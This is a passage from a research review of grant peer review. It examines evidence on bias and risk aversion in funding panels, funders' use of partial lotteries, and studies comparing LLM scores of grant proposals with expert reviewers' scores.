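From 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research ran two programmes, one in which reviewers concentrated on the proposed science and one in which they concentrated on the applicant. Witteman and colleagues (2019) analysed nearly 24,000 applications. After adjusting for age and field, they found that men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's in the first programme and 4.0 points higher in the second. A news report on the study, *Gender gaps in research funding are due to less favorable assessment*,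 interpreted this as reviewers marking down women as scientists but not their proposed research. That interpretation fits the evidence well, but applicants chose which programme to enter, and the data can't show whether reviewers undervalued women's records or whether those records reflected fewer earlier opportunities.

Only an experiment can keep a proposal the same while changing who appears to have written it. Forscher and colleagues (2019) took 48 real NIH proposals and replaced the applicants' names with ones that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. More than 400 scientists reviewed them. The names made no meaningful difference to the scores, as Williams reported at the time in *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*. This is strong evidence that names alone do not bias the first written reviews. It is much weaker evidence about panel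 discussions, where one reviewer's sceptical remark can influence the others. The experiment also could not test the effect of an applicant's reputation, because the names were invented, or detect disadvantages that had already shaped the proposals, such as a poorly equipped laboratory.

Gender gaps can also persist when reviewers don't know who applied. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden hides applicants' identities in one of its schemes, and its reviewers never meet. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* still found a small gap among 2,041 applications, mostly in the life sciences. The gender makeup of a field may matter more than the applicant's own gender. James et al., in *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates*, found that both men and women did worse in disciplines where most researchers are women.

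### Race and topic at the NIH

The racial gap at the NIH is much larger. Ginther and colleagues (2011) found that Black applicants between 2000 and 2006 were 55% as likely as white ones to win research funding. Education, employer and publication record explained part of the gap, but about 10 percentage points remained. This remainder doesn't show that reviewers were prejudiced, because applications may differ in ways that nobody recorded. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) reports that the gap has persisted.

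Nakamura and colleagues had reviewers score 1,200 past applications, some in their original form and some with identifying details blacked out. Redaction roughly halved the score gap between Black and white applicants, entirely by lowering white applicants' scores, while Black applicants' scores hardly changed. One explanation is a halo effect, in which a well-known name or university raises a score. Another is that applicants had written expecting reviewers to know who they were, so blacking out their achievements hurt those who relied on them most. Either would be compatible with Forscher's result, because changing an applicant's name leaves most of their prestige in place. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, which studied an award for young investigators, adds some support for the halo explanation.

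The other half of the gap remained after redaction, so it must come from the text, from clues that the redaction missed, or from both. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) found in *NIH peer review* that the scores reviewers gave on separate criteria, such as innovation and approach, completely accounted for the racial gap in overall scores. Reviewers were therefore not adding a further penalty in the overall score. Criterion scores can be biased too, so this finding does not explain why the gap exists.

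Hoppe and colleagues (2019) found that choice of topic accounted for over 20% of the funding gap. Black applicants more often proposed research on communities and populations, which the NIH funded less often than work on biological mechanisms. The topic also determines which NIH institute handles an application, and Lindner and Nakamura's figures show that the share of new applications funded ranged from 10% to 31% across institutes. Some of the topic effect may therefore come from how Congress and the NIH divide the budget rather than from reviewers disliking certain subjects, though community health researchers are at a disadvantage either way.

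### Novel ideas and close colleagues

Scientists often complain that panels prefer safe projects. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested this at a medical school by randomly assigning 15 research proposals to 142 expert reviewers. They measured novelty by how many pairs of keywords in a proposal had never appeared together in earlier publications. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. Random assignment rules out the possibility that harsher reviewers got the more novel work. But the study had no later results to compare with the scores, so the reviewers may have been right that some of the novel ideas were bad.

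Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined renewal decisions for more than 100,000 NIH grants. They measured risk in four ways, including how far a project disrupted its field and how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. On every measure, riskier grants were less likely to be renewed. The most disruptive tenth had a renewal rate 11 percentage points below that of the least disruptive tenth, and for scientists who had changed direction the difference was 7 points. Novel research, however, was renewed more often. Novelty differs from risk because a new topic may be quite certain to yield results.

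Part of the penalty for risk is surely reasonable, since one of the four measures counts grants that ended in either a breakthrough or a failure, and a funder has good grounds not to renew a failure. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept this but suspect the penalty is too high, because the risky grants that did win renewal went on to produce papers that patents cited more often. Li and Agha's results point in the other direction. In their data, a review score 10 percentile points worse went with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%, a bigger drop than for citations in general, so reviewers had some ability to spot exceptional work. Both studies cover only projects that had already won a grant, so neither can show whether panels reject the boldest ideas at the first attempt.

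One proposed remedy is the golden ticket, which lets a single enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found in *Choose Your Moments* that scientists like to fund projects on which reviewers disagree, and estimated that following this preference would change about 10% of marginal decisions. The rejected papers Wang studied give little support for golden tickets. Those with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well as a random draw, and almost 8 percentile points worse than those with the best average score. However, Wang measured average citations, and a golden ticket is meant to find the rare paper that changes a field.

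Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, examined NIH panels whose members had cited an applicant's earlier work. To judge the quality of rejected applications, she looked for papers on the same topic that were published too soon for the grant to have funded them. Members close to the applicant's work were better at telling strong applications from weak ones, but they also favoured applicants in their own area. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so excluding these reviewers could make decisions worse. They were generous to work in their own area, whereas close experts in Boudreau's experiment were harsh, perhaps because the NIH panellists knew the applicants and had a stake in which fields got money. A trial registered in December 2025, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, is designed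 to test whether closer expertise improves reviewers' predictions.

### What an AI allocator would have to do better

An AI allocator that reproduced the average human score would save time but wouldn't choose better research. To improve on panels, it would have to predict something they miss, especially among the top fifth of applications, where Fang and colleagues found that scores predicted little. Li and Agha tested whether reviewers' scores predicted results beyond what an applicant's CV already did. An AI's score should similarly have to improve on predictions made from the CV and the panel's score together.

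Software trained on thousands of past reviews could plausibly average out many errors particular to one reviewer, such as unusually harsh standards or favoritism toward colleagues. It would not remove biases that reviewers share, such as favoring famous universities or avoiding risky projects. Deleting names from the training data would not be enough, since half the racial gap in Nakamura's experiment remained after redaction.

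Training an AI system on results instead of scores can also mislead it, because results depend partly on who was funded before. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a Dutch study of young researchers whose almost identical scores fell just above or below a funding cutoff. Over the next eight years, those who had just won collected more than twice as much further funding as those who had just lost. The study did not find that better research explained the difference, and part of it arose because the losers applied less often. An AI system that learned from these careers would treat a long list of grants as a sign of talent, even though some of that list began with a decision that could have gone either way.

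## What have funders learned from drawing lots?

When reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals near the funding line, a funder can draw lots to choose among them. Several funders now do this, nearly always alongside expert review, and call it partial randomisation.

### Where the draw comes in the process

A full lottery would need no reviewers and cost almost nothing to run, but among eligible applicants, a hopeless proposal would have the same chance of funding as a brilliant one. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that such lotteries are rare.

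Most funders that use a lottery first ask reviewers which proposals meet a minimum standard, then draw among all of those. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out a flaw in this design. If every reviewer gives one proposal a 6 and another a 4, and both pass, the draw may fund the second and reject the first.

A tie-break lottery largely avoids this. The funder supports the clear winners, rejects the clear losers and draws lots only among proposals near the funding cutoff. But reviewers still have to score and rank every proposal.

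### How the Swiss National Science Foundation breaks ties

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, uses a lottery to break ties. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) set out the method and tested it on past applications. Several of these researchers worked for the SNSF.

Panel members discuss each proposal and then vote from 1 to 6. The SNSF keeps the votes hidden until everyone has voted, which makes it harder to follow a senior colleague's lead. A statistical model then splits each vote into the quality of the proposal, the usual strictness of the voter and random error, so a 4 from a harsh voter counts for more than a 4 from a generous one. The model also gives the probability that any one proposal is better than any other. These probabilities produce an expected rank:

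expected rank = 1 + the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better

Suppose proposal A has an 80% chance of being better than B and a 90% chance of being better than C, while B has a 60% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.3. B's is 1 + 0.8 + 0.4, or 2.2, and C's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6, or 2.5. An ordinary list would put B and C a full place apart, but their expected ranks differ by only 0.3 because the votes barely separate them.

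The funder sets a provisional funding line at the last proposal it can afford. The model gives each proposal a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. Proposals whose range crosses the line go into the draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

Heyard and colleagues applied this method to fellowship applications from February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. With the new method, it would have funded five, rejected five and chosen two of the other four by lot. The science and engineering panel would also have chosen two of four by lot, and the other three panels would not have held a draw. Across all five panels, only four of the 32 fellowships would have depended on chance.

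The number is this low partly because the ranges are narrow. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% figure a political choice, made to keep the draws small. A proposal's true rank has an even chance of lying outside its range, so the method treats many proposals as different on weak evidence. With 95% ranges, many more proposals would enter the draw.

### Who applies and who wins

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to award research grants by lottery. Since 2013 it has used one for its Explorer Grants, which pay NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for ideas that could transform a field. Three panel members read each anonymous six-page proposal and vote on whether the idea is potentially transformative and viable. Proposals with at least two yes votes go into a spreadsheet, which assigns them random numbers.

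*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports that the council received 394 applications between 2013 and 2019. Panels rejected 308 of them, about ten times as many as the 30 that lost the draw. The remaining 56 won, which is 65% of the applications that got past the panels. In two of the seven years, no application lost the draw.

At Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, even more of the selection came before the draw. Its "Experiment!" programme offered up to €120,000 for risky research. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that more than 5,000 researchers applied over eight rounds and 183 won. From 2017, the foundation's staff cut each round to between 80 and 120 applications. If the rounds were similar in size, staff removed about five in six applications before any outside scientist saw them. A jury then chose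 15 to 20 favourites to fund. The foundation put all the applications the jury considered fundable, including the favourites, into a lottery drum and drew the same number again.

Women won one in six of these grants before 2017 and one in four afterwards, about their share of applicants. Knoke attributes the rise to early-career researchers, who did better in the draw and are more often women. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), an account of a talk by the programme's director, adds that researchers in less common subjects also won more grants. The mix of applicants changed little, which suggests that the new selection process caused these shifts.

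The British Academy's experience was almost the reverse. Since 2022 it has drawn lots for small grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences, after its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold. About 60% pass. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives these results:

| Researchers' background | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
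|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% → 19% | 11% → 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% → 4% | 2% → 3% |

Each group's share of awards rose by as many percentage points as its share of applications, but remained slightly lower. Most of the change in who won therefore came from a change in who applied. The draw gives everyone in it the same chance, so the remaining gaps must come from the Fellows' judgements at the threshold, luck or rounding.

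Applications rose by about 70%. The general rise in grant applications probably explains only part of this, since applications for the academy's postdoctoral fellowships, which the trial did not cover, grew by 14% in RoRI's figures. The British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications in the 2025–26 round. If 60% passed the threshold again, each application that passed had about a one in three chance of an award.

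A German foundation that funds university teaching has tried drawing lots before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues studied the programme, Freiraum, in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025). In 2024 the foundation received 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters, drew 500 at random and invited full proposals for those. Reviewers assessed the 461 that arrived, and the foundation funded 152. Women's share of awards was 47%, up from 38% in 2022, although the 90% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1 to 18 percentage points. The 2022 round was also first come, first served, which may have favoured people who could write a proposal at short notice, so the comparison doesn't show how the lottery would do against ordinary peer review.

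### Did the research get better or worse?

There is little evidence on how projects chosen by lot compare with those chosen by a jury. Knoke reports that 60% of the projects chosen by the Volkswagen jury led to publications, as did 60% of those drawn by lot, and that the two groups did not differ in patent applications. DORA adds that later funding and careers were also similar. This is encouraging, but the groups were small. Even if all 183 grants had been split evenly between them, which overstates their size, the margin of error on the difference in publication rates would be about 14 percentage points. The jury's favourites were also entered in the draw, so the drawn group may have included some of them. Checking whether a project published anything would also miss the rare breakthrough that the programme was meant to find.

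HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, followed 88 winners and losers of the New Zealand draw for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39), and their papers received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The grants could therefore have reduced the number of papers by a third or raised it by more than a third. The trial measured the effect of receiving a grant, so it can't show whether a panel would have chosen better projects than the draw.

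The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to assess the results of grants that can last two years. For now, the best evidence that a draw sacrifices quality comes from Wang's study of rejected conference papers, in which choosing by average review score beat a lottery. But Wang's lottery included every rejected paper, while funders usually draw only from proposals that have passed a threshold. Removing the weakest proposals first would probably reduce the advantage of choosing by score.

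### The cost of competing

The case for lotteries rests partly on the time that competitions waste. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, modelled researchers who decide how much effort to put into a proposal. Each researcher tries to maximise

(v + v₀) × chance of winning − (1 − k) × cost of writing

Here v is the scientific value of the project and v₀ is any private reward for winning, such as promotion. Applicants lose the research they could have done instead of writing, and k is the share of that loss they recover because writing sharpens their ideas. The model assumes that good ideas are easier to write up well.

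As awards become scarcer, researchers with good ideas have to write stronger proposals to stay ahead of the next best. If reviewers were perfect and very many applicants competed for one award, the effort wasted on proposals would be worth as much as the winning project.

In a lottery, applicants compete only for a place in the draw. If a share q of them qualify and a share p win, a place is worth p/q of an award, and applicants reduce their effort in proportion. The effort wasted per award therefore depends only on q. Applicants waste no more effort per award when a funder draws 15% of all applicants from the best 45% than when it funds the whole 45%.

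The table works this out for Gross and Bergstrom's main example, assuming perfect reviewers and no private reward. The units are arbitrary.

| | Average value of a funded project | Effort wasted per award | Net gain per award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition that funds the top 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Draw that funds 15% from the top 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

The draw funds projects worth 18% less on average, but science gains more overall. If winning also brings a private reward of 0.25, the competition wastes 0.85 per award, which is more than the funded research is worth. The draw still produces a small gain in that case. Gross and Bergstrom did not base these values on data, so the table shows how a lottery could help, but not by how much.

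Applicants' behaviour gives the model limited support so far. In Liu and colleagues' survey of Explorer Grant applicants, 75% said that the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their application, and only 16% spent less. The lottery gave them little reason to cut that time, because they still had to convince a panel, and those who did were more likely than not to win.

Holding the draw first saves effort more directly, because most applicants never write a full proposal. Luebber and colleagues estimated that running Freiraum this way in 2024 cost €4.2 million in working time, and that ordinary review would have cost €13.1 million. The second figure depends on how many applicants said they would have written a full proposal anyway. The outlines still took about 11 hours each, including collaborators' time, or roughly 65,000 hours for all 6,033. That is about twice the time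 spent on the 461 full proposals.

### Objections to lotteries

Some researchers object to lotteries on principle. According to Knoke, critics at a 2022 Volkswagen Foundation conference argued that funding decisions must always be based on scientific quality and that anything else risks becoming arbitrary. A panel can tell rejected applicants what was wrong with their proposals so they can improve them or challenge the decision, but a draw gives them no such feedback. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that giving peer review less weight could damage public trust.

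Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, reply that the existing system is already "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". They propose that reviewers identify the best 20–30% of proposals when there is money for 10%, and that a computer draw the winners. Applicants whose proposals didn't qualify for the draw would still get written criticism. Those who qualified but lost would be entered in the next draw four months later, and could blame bad luck instead of their own work. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that the British Academy's chief executive has seen rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily.

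This is a good reply for proposals that reviewers can't separate, since a panel's reasons for preferring one of them may be little more than a justification for a chance result, but it is a poor defence of a draw that includes proposals of clearly different quality. Applicants seem to agree. In the New Zealand survey, 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants but only 40% for other types of grant, and several said they wanted outstanding proposals funded first.

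Even the 63% may overstate support for the lottery. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 61% of winners answered the survey, compared with only 24% of those the panel had rejected, and winners were much more likely to favour the lottery (78% against 44%). Only five people replied from the group with the most reason to resent the lottery, those who had passed the panel and then lost the draw. Three of the five accepted it for Explorer Grants, and none supported it for other grants.

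Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, agree with a commentator that a major barrier to funding lotteries is political, because agencies are reluctant to admit that peer review can't reliably rank applications.

A more practical objection is that lotteries attract more entries when entering takes little effort. Freiraum received 23% more outlines in its second lottery than in its first. Each entry has the same chance in a draw, so a group that submits five versions of an idea has about five times the chance of a group that submits one. Fang and Casadevall would allow each researcher one entry per draw, and Freiraum excluded identical or very similar outlines from the same group. Neither rule stops colleagues from each entering a slightly different project, and AI makes such variations easy to write. A quality threshold discourages careless entries, but someone has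 to read every entry to apply it, which brings back the workload the lottery was meant to reduce.

### A baseline for AI allocators

Fang and Casadevall compare a grant lottery to an index fund, which buys the whole market cheaply instead of paying a manager to pick shares. They cite an analysis in which only 2 of 2,862 funds stayed in the top quarter for five years in a row. The analogy is imperfect because share prices already reflect what other investors have learned, whereas in a grant lottery the reviewers who set the threshold must supply that knowledge. But it suggests that an AI allocator's choices should at least turn out better than a random draw from the same proposals. Otherwise, the funder could skip the ranking.

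Suppose a funder has money for 20 of 100 fundable proposals, and 30 of the 100 would succeed. A draw would pick six successes on average. An AI allocator that picked seven in one funding round would prove very little, because a draw would do at least as well nearly four times in ten. The comparison also has to use only proposals that have already passed the threshold, because almost any competent system would beat a draw if the pool included obviously bad ones. Average human scores beat a draw in Wang's data, so an AI allocator that does so may still be worse than the reviewers it replaces.

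A draw is unbiased, but it can't correct bias in how its entrants were selected. If a funder used AI for triage and then drew lots among the remaining proposals, every proposal the AI had wrongly rejected would stay rejected.

Once a proposal is in the draw, better wording cannot improve its chances. Any ranking, by people or AI, gives applicants an incentive to keep polishing, and in Gross and Bergstrom's model a more accurate ranking can strengthen that incentive. When awards are scarce, unreliable reviewers discourage the best applicants from spending too long on their proposals, because small improvements barely change their odds. An AI allocator that judged proposals more accurately than a panel could therefore choose better projects but waste more of researchers' time.

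AI writing tools could remove much of that waste by making proposals easier to polish. But in the model, proposals are informative only because good ideas are easier to write up well. If software can write up a weak idea just as convincingly, reviewers and AI allocators that judge the text will be less able to outperform a random draw.

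## How closely do AI scores of grant proposals match those of experts?

The best evidence on LLMs as judges of grant proposals comes from Thelwall and colleagues, who had six models score the 2,267 UKRI applications from 2023 and compared the results with reviewers' and panellists' scores.

Unsuccessful applications are confidential, so UKRI kept the data in a secure computing environment with no internet access. The researchers therefore couldn't use commercial services such as ChatGPT and had to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run locally. They used four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, along with DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B, two Chinese reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering.

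Thelwall and colleagues gave each LLM UKRI's assessment criteria with the application. LLM output is partly random, so the same request can produce a 4 one time and a 5 the next. They made use of this variation by asking repeatedly with slightly different wording and averaging the scores. A proposal that gets four 4s and a 5 averages 4.2, so it ranks just above one that gets a 4 every time. They collected ten scores per application from the Gemma models and five from the slower reasoning models.

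Gemma 3 27B, the largest of its family, did best. With ten prompts, its scores had an average correlation over the four calls of 0.26 with the mean reviewer score and 0.17 with the mean panel prescore. Five prompts gave 0.24 with reviewers, so more repetition would probably add little.

### Is it as good as another reviewer?

Gemma agreed less with individual UKRI reviewers (a correlation of 0.19) than they agreed with one another (0.24). Its correlation of 0.26 was with an average of several reviewers, in which some of their individual errors cancel out. If reviewers' errors are independent, an extra human reviewer would have had a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of three others. This figure is √(0.24 × 0.49), where 0.49 is the reliability of an average of three reviews.

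Thelwall and colleagues estimate that someone who followed Gemma would pick the better of two proposals 57–61% of the time, depending on the call, if the average reviewer score is right about which is better. An extra human reviewer would do so about 61% of the time. The gap looks a little wider if the funder has money for the top fifth of proposals and scores follow a bell curve. Gemma's scores would then select 31% of the proposals that the reviewers' average would select, compared with 35% for an extra reviewer and 20% for random selection. The project's web page, the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, lists simulations of review with LLM scores among the project's aims, and these could provide counts to replace such estimates.

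Gemma agreed much less with the panels. Its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with those of individual panellists, compared with 0.38 between panellists. The LLM was at a disadvantage because it hadn't seen the reviews that all the panellists had read. But panels score the shortlisted proposals, which funders find hardest to choose between, and a correlation of 0.17 means that the LLM would rank a pair of proposals in the same order as the panel only about 55% of the time. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that LLM scores might replace random selection where funders now use it. Such a small improvement over chance is a weak reason to do so, since any bias in the LLM would push every close decision in the same direction.

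### Small models with part of the application

UKRI supplied only two sections of each application, the vision and the approach. Its criteria also cover the team's ability, costs, ethics and data management, which the LLMs had to judge without the relevant sections. Thelwall and colleagues therefore consider their correlations conservative. Gemma 3 27B was also a modest model when they chose it in 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

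LLMs' scores are also too high and closely bunched for a pass mark to be useful. If UKRI had set a pass mark at the reviewers' average score in the second social science call, more than 99% of applications would have passed with Gemma's scores. Ranking the applications avoids this problem, but differences of a few hundredths of a point would then determine many of the ranks.

### Allowing for noise in the human scores

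Even a perfect judge couldn't fully match an average of three reviews, because the average still contains noise. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the human scores' reliability, which the Spearman–Brown formula puts at 0.49 for three reviewers:

0.26 / √0.49 = 0.26 / 0.70 ≈ 0.37

This estimates how closely Gemma would match the average of an unlimited number of reviewers. The 0.49 is approximate because applications usually had between two and six reviewers. But the figures for individual reviewers don't depend on that number, and they give almost the same answer (0.186 / √0.242, or 0.38). The four calls taken separately give between 0.36 and 0.40.

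The table puts Gemma and human reviewers on the same scale. Its figures are based on the assumptions that Gemma's errors are independent of the reviewers' and that the funder gives each score the best possible weight.

| Scores from | Correlation with the average of unlimited reviewers |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and Gemma | 0.66 |
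| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and Gemma | 0.72 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

Going by these figures, Gemma adds about half as much accuracy as a human reviewer. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an LLM could replace one human reviewer in the first round. With three reviewers, this would reduce accuracy about half as much as dropping the third reviewer without a replacement.

The correction makes the strong assumption that reviewers share one idea of quality and differ only through error. If half of them cared mainly about usefulness and half about originality, an LLM that judged originality perfectly would still get a mediocre correlation. The correction also doesn't remove prejudices that reviewers share.

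### Scoring from the summary alone

In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall used the Swedish fellowship applications in which Wennerås and Wold had looked for sexism. They scanned 142 applications from 1994, translated those in Swedish, removed personal details and had six LLMs score the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence. The LLMs scored the applications once with only the title and summary and once with the main text as well.

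The average correlation with expert scores was 0.22. Gemma 3 27B again did best, and its correlation was higher with titles and summaries (0.33) than with full texts (0.24). None of the other models clearly benefited from the full text either. With 142 applications, each correlation is uncertain by about ±0.16, so Gemma's difference may be due to chance. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that neither input is clearly better.

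Even a tie between scores based on summaries and scores based on full proposals is odd, because a summary rarely contains enough detail to show whether the methods would work. Sandström and Thelwall call the scores "pattern-based guesses". The LLMs may have learned which topics and approaches experts in a field tend to rate highly, without assessing the particular plan. A more favorable explanation is that good researchers also write good summaries, and that a medium-sized model is worse at identifying the important points in a long scanned document. Under either explanation, funders should worry that a fatal flaw deep in the main text would hardly change the score. Researchers can test this by adding flaws to sound proposals and checking how much the scores fall.

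For comparison, two expert panels had both scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.81). The LLMs were at a disadvantage because fellowships depend heavily on the person, and the LLMs had to score competence with the personal details removed. In a country as small as Sweden, the expert reviewers may have known many of the applicants.

### Do stronger models agree more?

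Confidentiality makes it hard to test commercial models on real applications, so several tests have used short proposals written for the purpose. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams working on 20 machine learning questions. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated best with the human panel's average scores, at 0.46, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.42. Individual reviewers reached 0.58, but this figure is inflated because each reviewer's own scores were part of the average. Three people scoring at random would each correlate at about 0.58 with the average of the three, so the comparison can't show whether people or models were better judges.

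Chen and colleagues also found that a model can give scores close to the panel's and still rank proposals badly. Qwen 2.5 72B's scores differed from the panel's by an average of 0.58 points on a five-point scale, about the same as an individual reviewer's. But its ranking of proposals that addressed the same question was almost unrelated to the panel's, with a correlation of 0.07. A model that gives nearly every proposal the same middling score will rarely be far off, but it doesn't help choose between them. The models generally matched people best on detail and clarity, and did worse on novelty and feasibility.

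*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, July 2026) tested two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, as reviewers. Each of eight projects had four one-page plans, one written by a researcher and one each by ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Four physicists gave DeepSeek's plans the highest average score and ChatGPT's the lowest. Both AI reviewers ranked ChatGPT's plans first and the researchers' plans last, about a point below the AI-written ones. The physicists often disagreed with each other, so their ranking is uncertain, but a more capable model clearly doesn't automatically share experts' preferences.

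Newer models still often give high scores. Li, Zhao and Sun (2026) reported in *New Biotechnology* that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus mostly scored 12 grant proposals between 3.2 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 4, while people averaged 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception, scoring the student proposals 0.83 points below the human panel.

LLMs do better on finished papers. In *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, Jiang and Ng describe an AI reviewer that looks up related work and scores a paper on seven qualities. They used 150 submissions to the ICLR conference to work out how to combine the seven scores into one, then tested the result on 147 others. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.42 with those of a single human reviewer, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. *Just Ask the Model* reports a similar result for GPT-5 Pro on 60 working papers in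 economics and social science. These comparisons are fair, and they suggest that a strong model could serve as one more reviewer of papers. They are weaker evidence about proposals, which are harder to judge.

Combining scores from several LLMs may help less than the models' agreement with each other suggests. Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, had ChatGPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 score 160 abstracts for a children's hospital's research meeting. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores match perfectly. For overall scores, it was 0.80 among the three models but between 0.38 and 0.55 between each model and human reviewers. For the impact of the research, it was 0.76 among the models but between 0.04 and 0.31 with human reviewers. Averaging the three models' scores would give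 a stable result, but it would keep any errors they share.

Simpler software can also beat an LLM. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could identify which of 959 proposals fitted the priorities of an Indian funding call. An LLM kept 46% of the 323 proposals that a committee had selected, while a program that searched for hand-picked keywords kept 79%. The researchers gave the LLM strict rules for excluding proposals, so more lenient ones might have narrowed the gap.

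### A tournament at Stanford

Funders can avoid bunched scores by asking an LLM which of two proposals is better. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that does this, built by Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems. Several AI agents first analyse each proposal and review the relevant literature. Another agent then compares proposals two at a time, making more than a thousand comparisons. The results are used to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess, where beating a highly rated opponent earns more points. With about 70 proposals a year, each is compared roughly 30 times.

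Stanford Impact Labs tried the system on more than 200 past applications from four years. It judged the AI "on par" with its generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals it had eventually funded. These reviewers are the academics, practitioners and staff who draw up its shortlists. Ranking a year's applications with the AI took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process.

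The account gives no correlations or error rates, so "on par" could cover a fairly large difference. The comparison also favoured the human reviewers, because a proposal normally had to make their shortlist before it could win funding, which makes the AI's result more impressive. However, the projects were already under way or finished, and the account describes no safeguard against the AI's training data or literature searches revealing which ones had won. A test on new applications avoids this problem. Stanford Impact Labs ran the system alongside its 2025–26 round, but decision-makers saw the AI's reports before settling the shortlist, and the reports influenced some marginal cases. Agreement between the AI and the final choices in that round would therefore partly reflect the reports' influence.

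### Matching experts and being right

The AI's shortlists at Stanford differed somewhat from the human ones. Stanford Impact Labs thinks the AI may have detected something its reviewers missed. That may be right, but a comparison with past funding decisions can't confirm it, because every proposal that the AI scored highly and the reviewers turned down counts as an error, however good the project would have been.

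Training an AI system to imitate reviewers, as Jiang and Ng did, would bring its scores closer to theirs but would not remove the biases the reviewers share. High agreement on past applications also might not carry over to new subjects. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that human experts may respond better than an LLM to an emerging problem, such as a new virus, on which the LLM may have had little training data.

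Low agreement doesn't prove that an LLM is a bad judge either. If experts' scores correlate with the results of projects at a, and an LLM's scores correlate with the experts' at b, the LLM's own correlation with results can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose a is 0.19, the corrected estimate for NIH panels, and b is 0.37, the corrected figure for Gemma. If the LLM's scores contained no information about a project's prospects beyond what they shared with the experts' scores, their correlation with results would be 0.07. But the formula allows any value from −0.84 to 0.98. The extremes are implausible, though only results from actual projects, including some that the experts would have rejected, could narrow the range.

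## How well does AI choose experiments for beamlines, telescopes and laboratories?

Large facilities should provide a better test than grants of whether AI can choose well, because their results come sooner. The Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which uses neutron beams to study the structure of materials, has the records for such a test. It typically receives more than 500 proposals every six months. At most three experts score each proposal, and each expert reads no more than nine, so a proposal's rank depends partly on how strict its reviewers are.

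### Ranking proposals two at a time

In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) tried another method on proposals from 20 past cycles at three of the facility's beamlines. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash two proposals at a time and told it to summarise both, compare them and then name a winner or declare a tie. It compared every pair within each cycle.

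To turn the wins into a ranking, Ding and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal i a strength s_i. The probability that proposal i beats proposal j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

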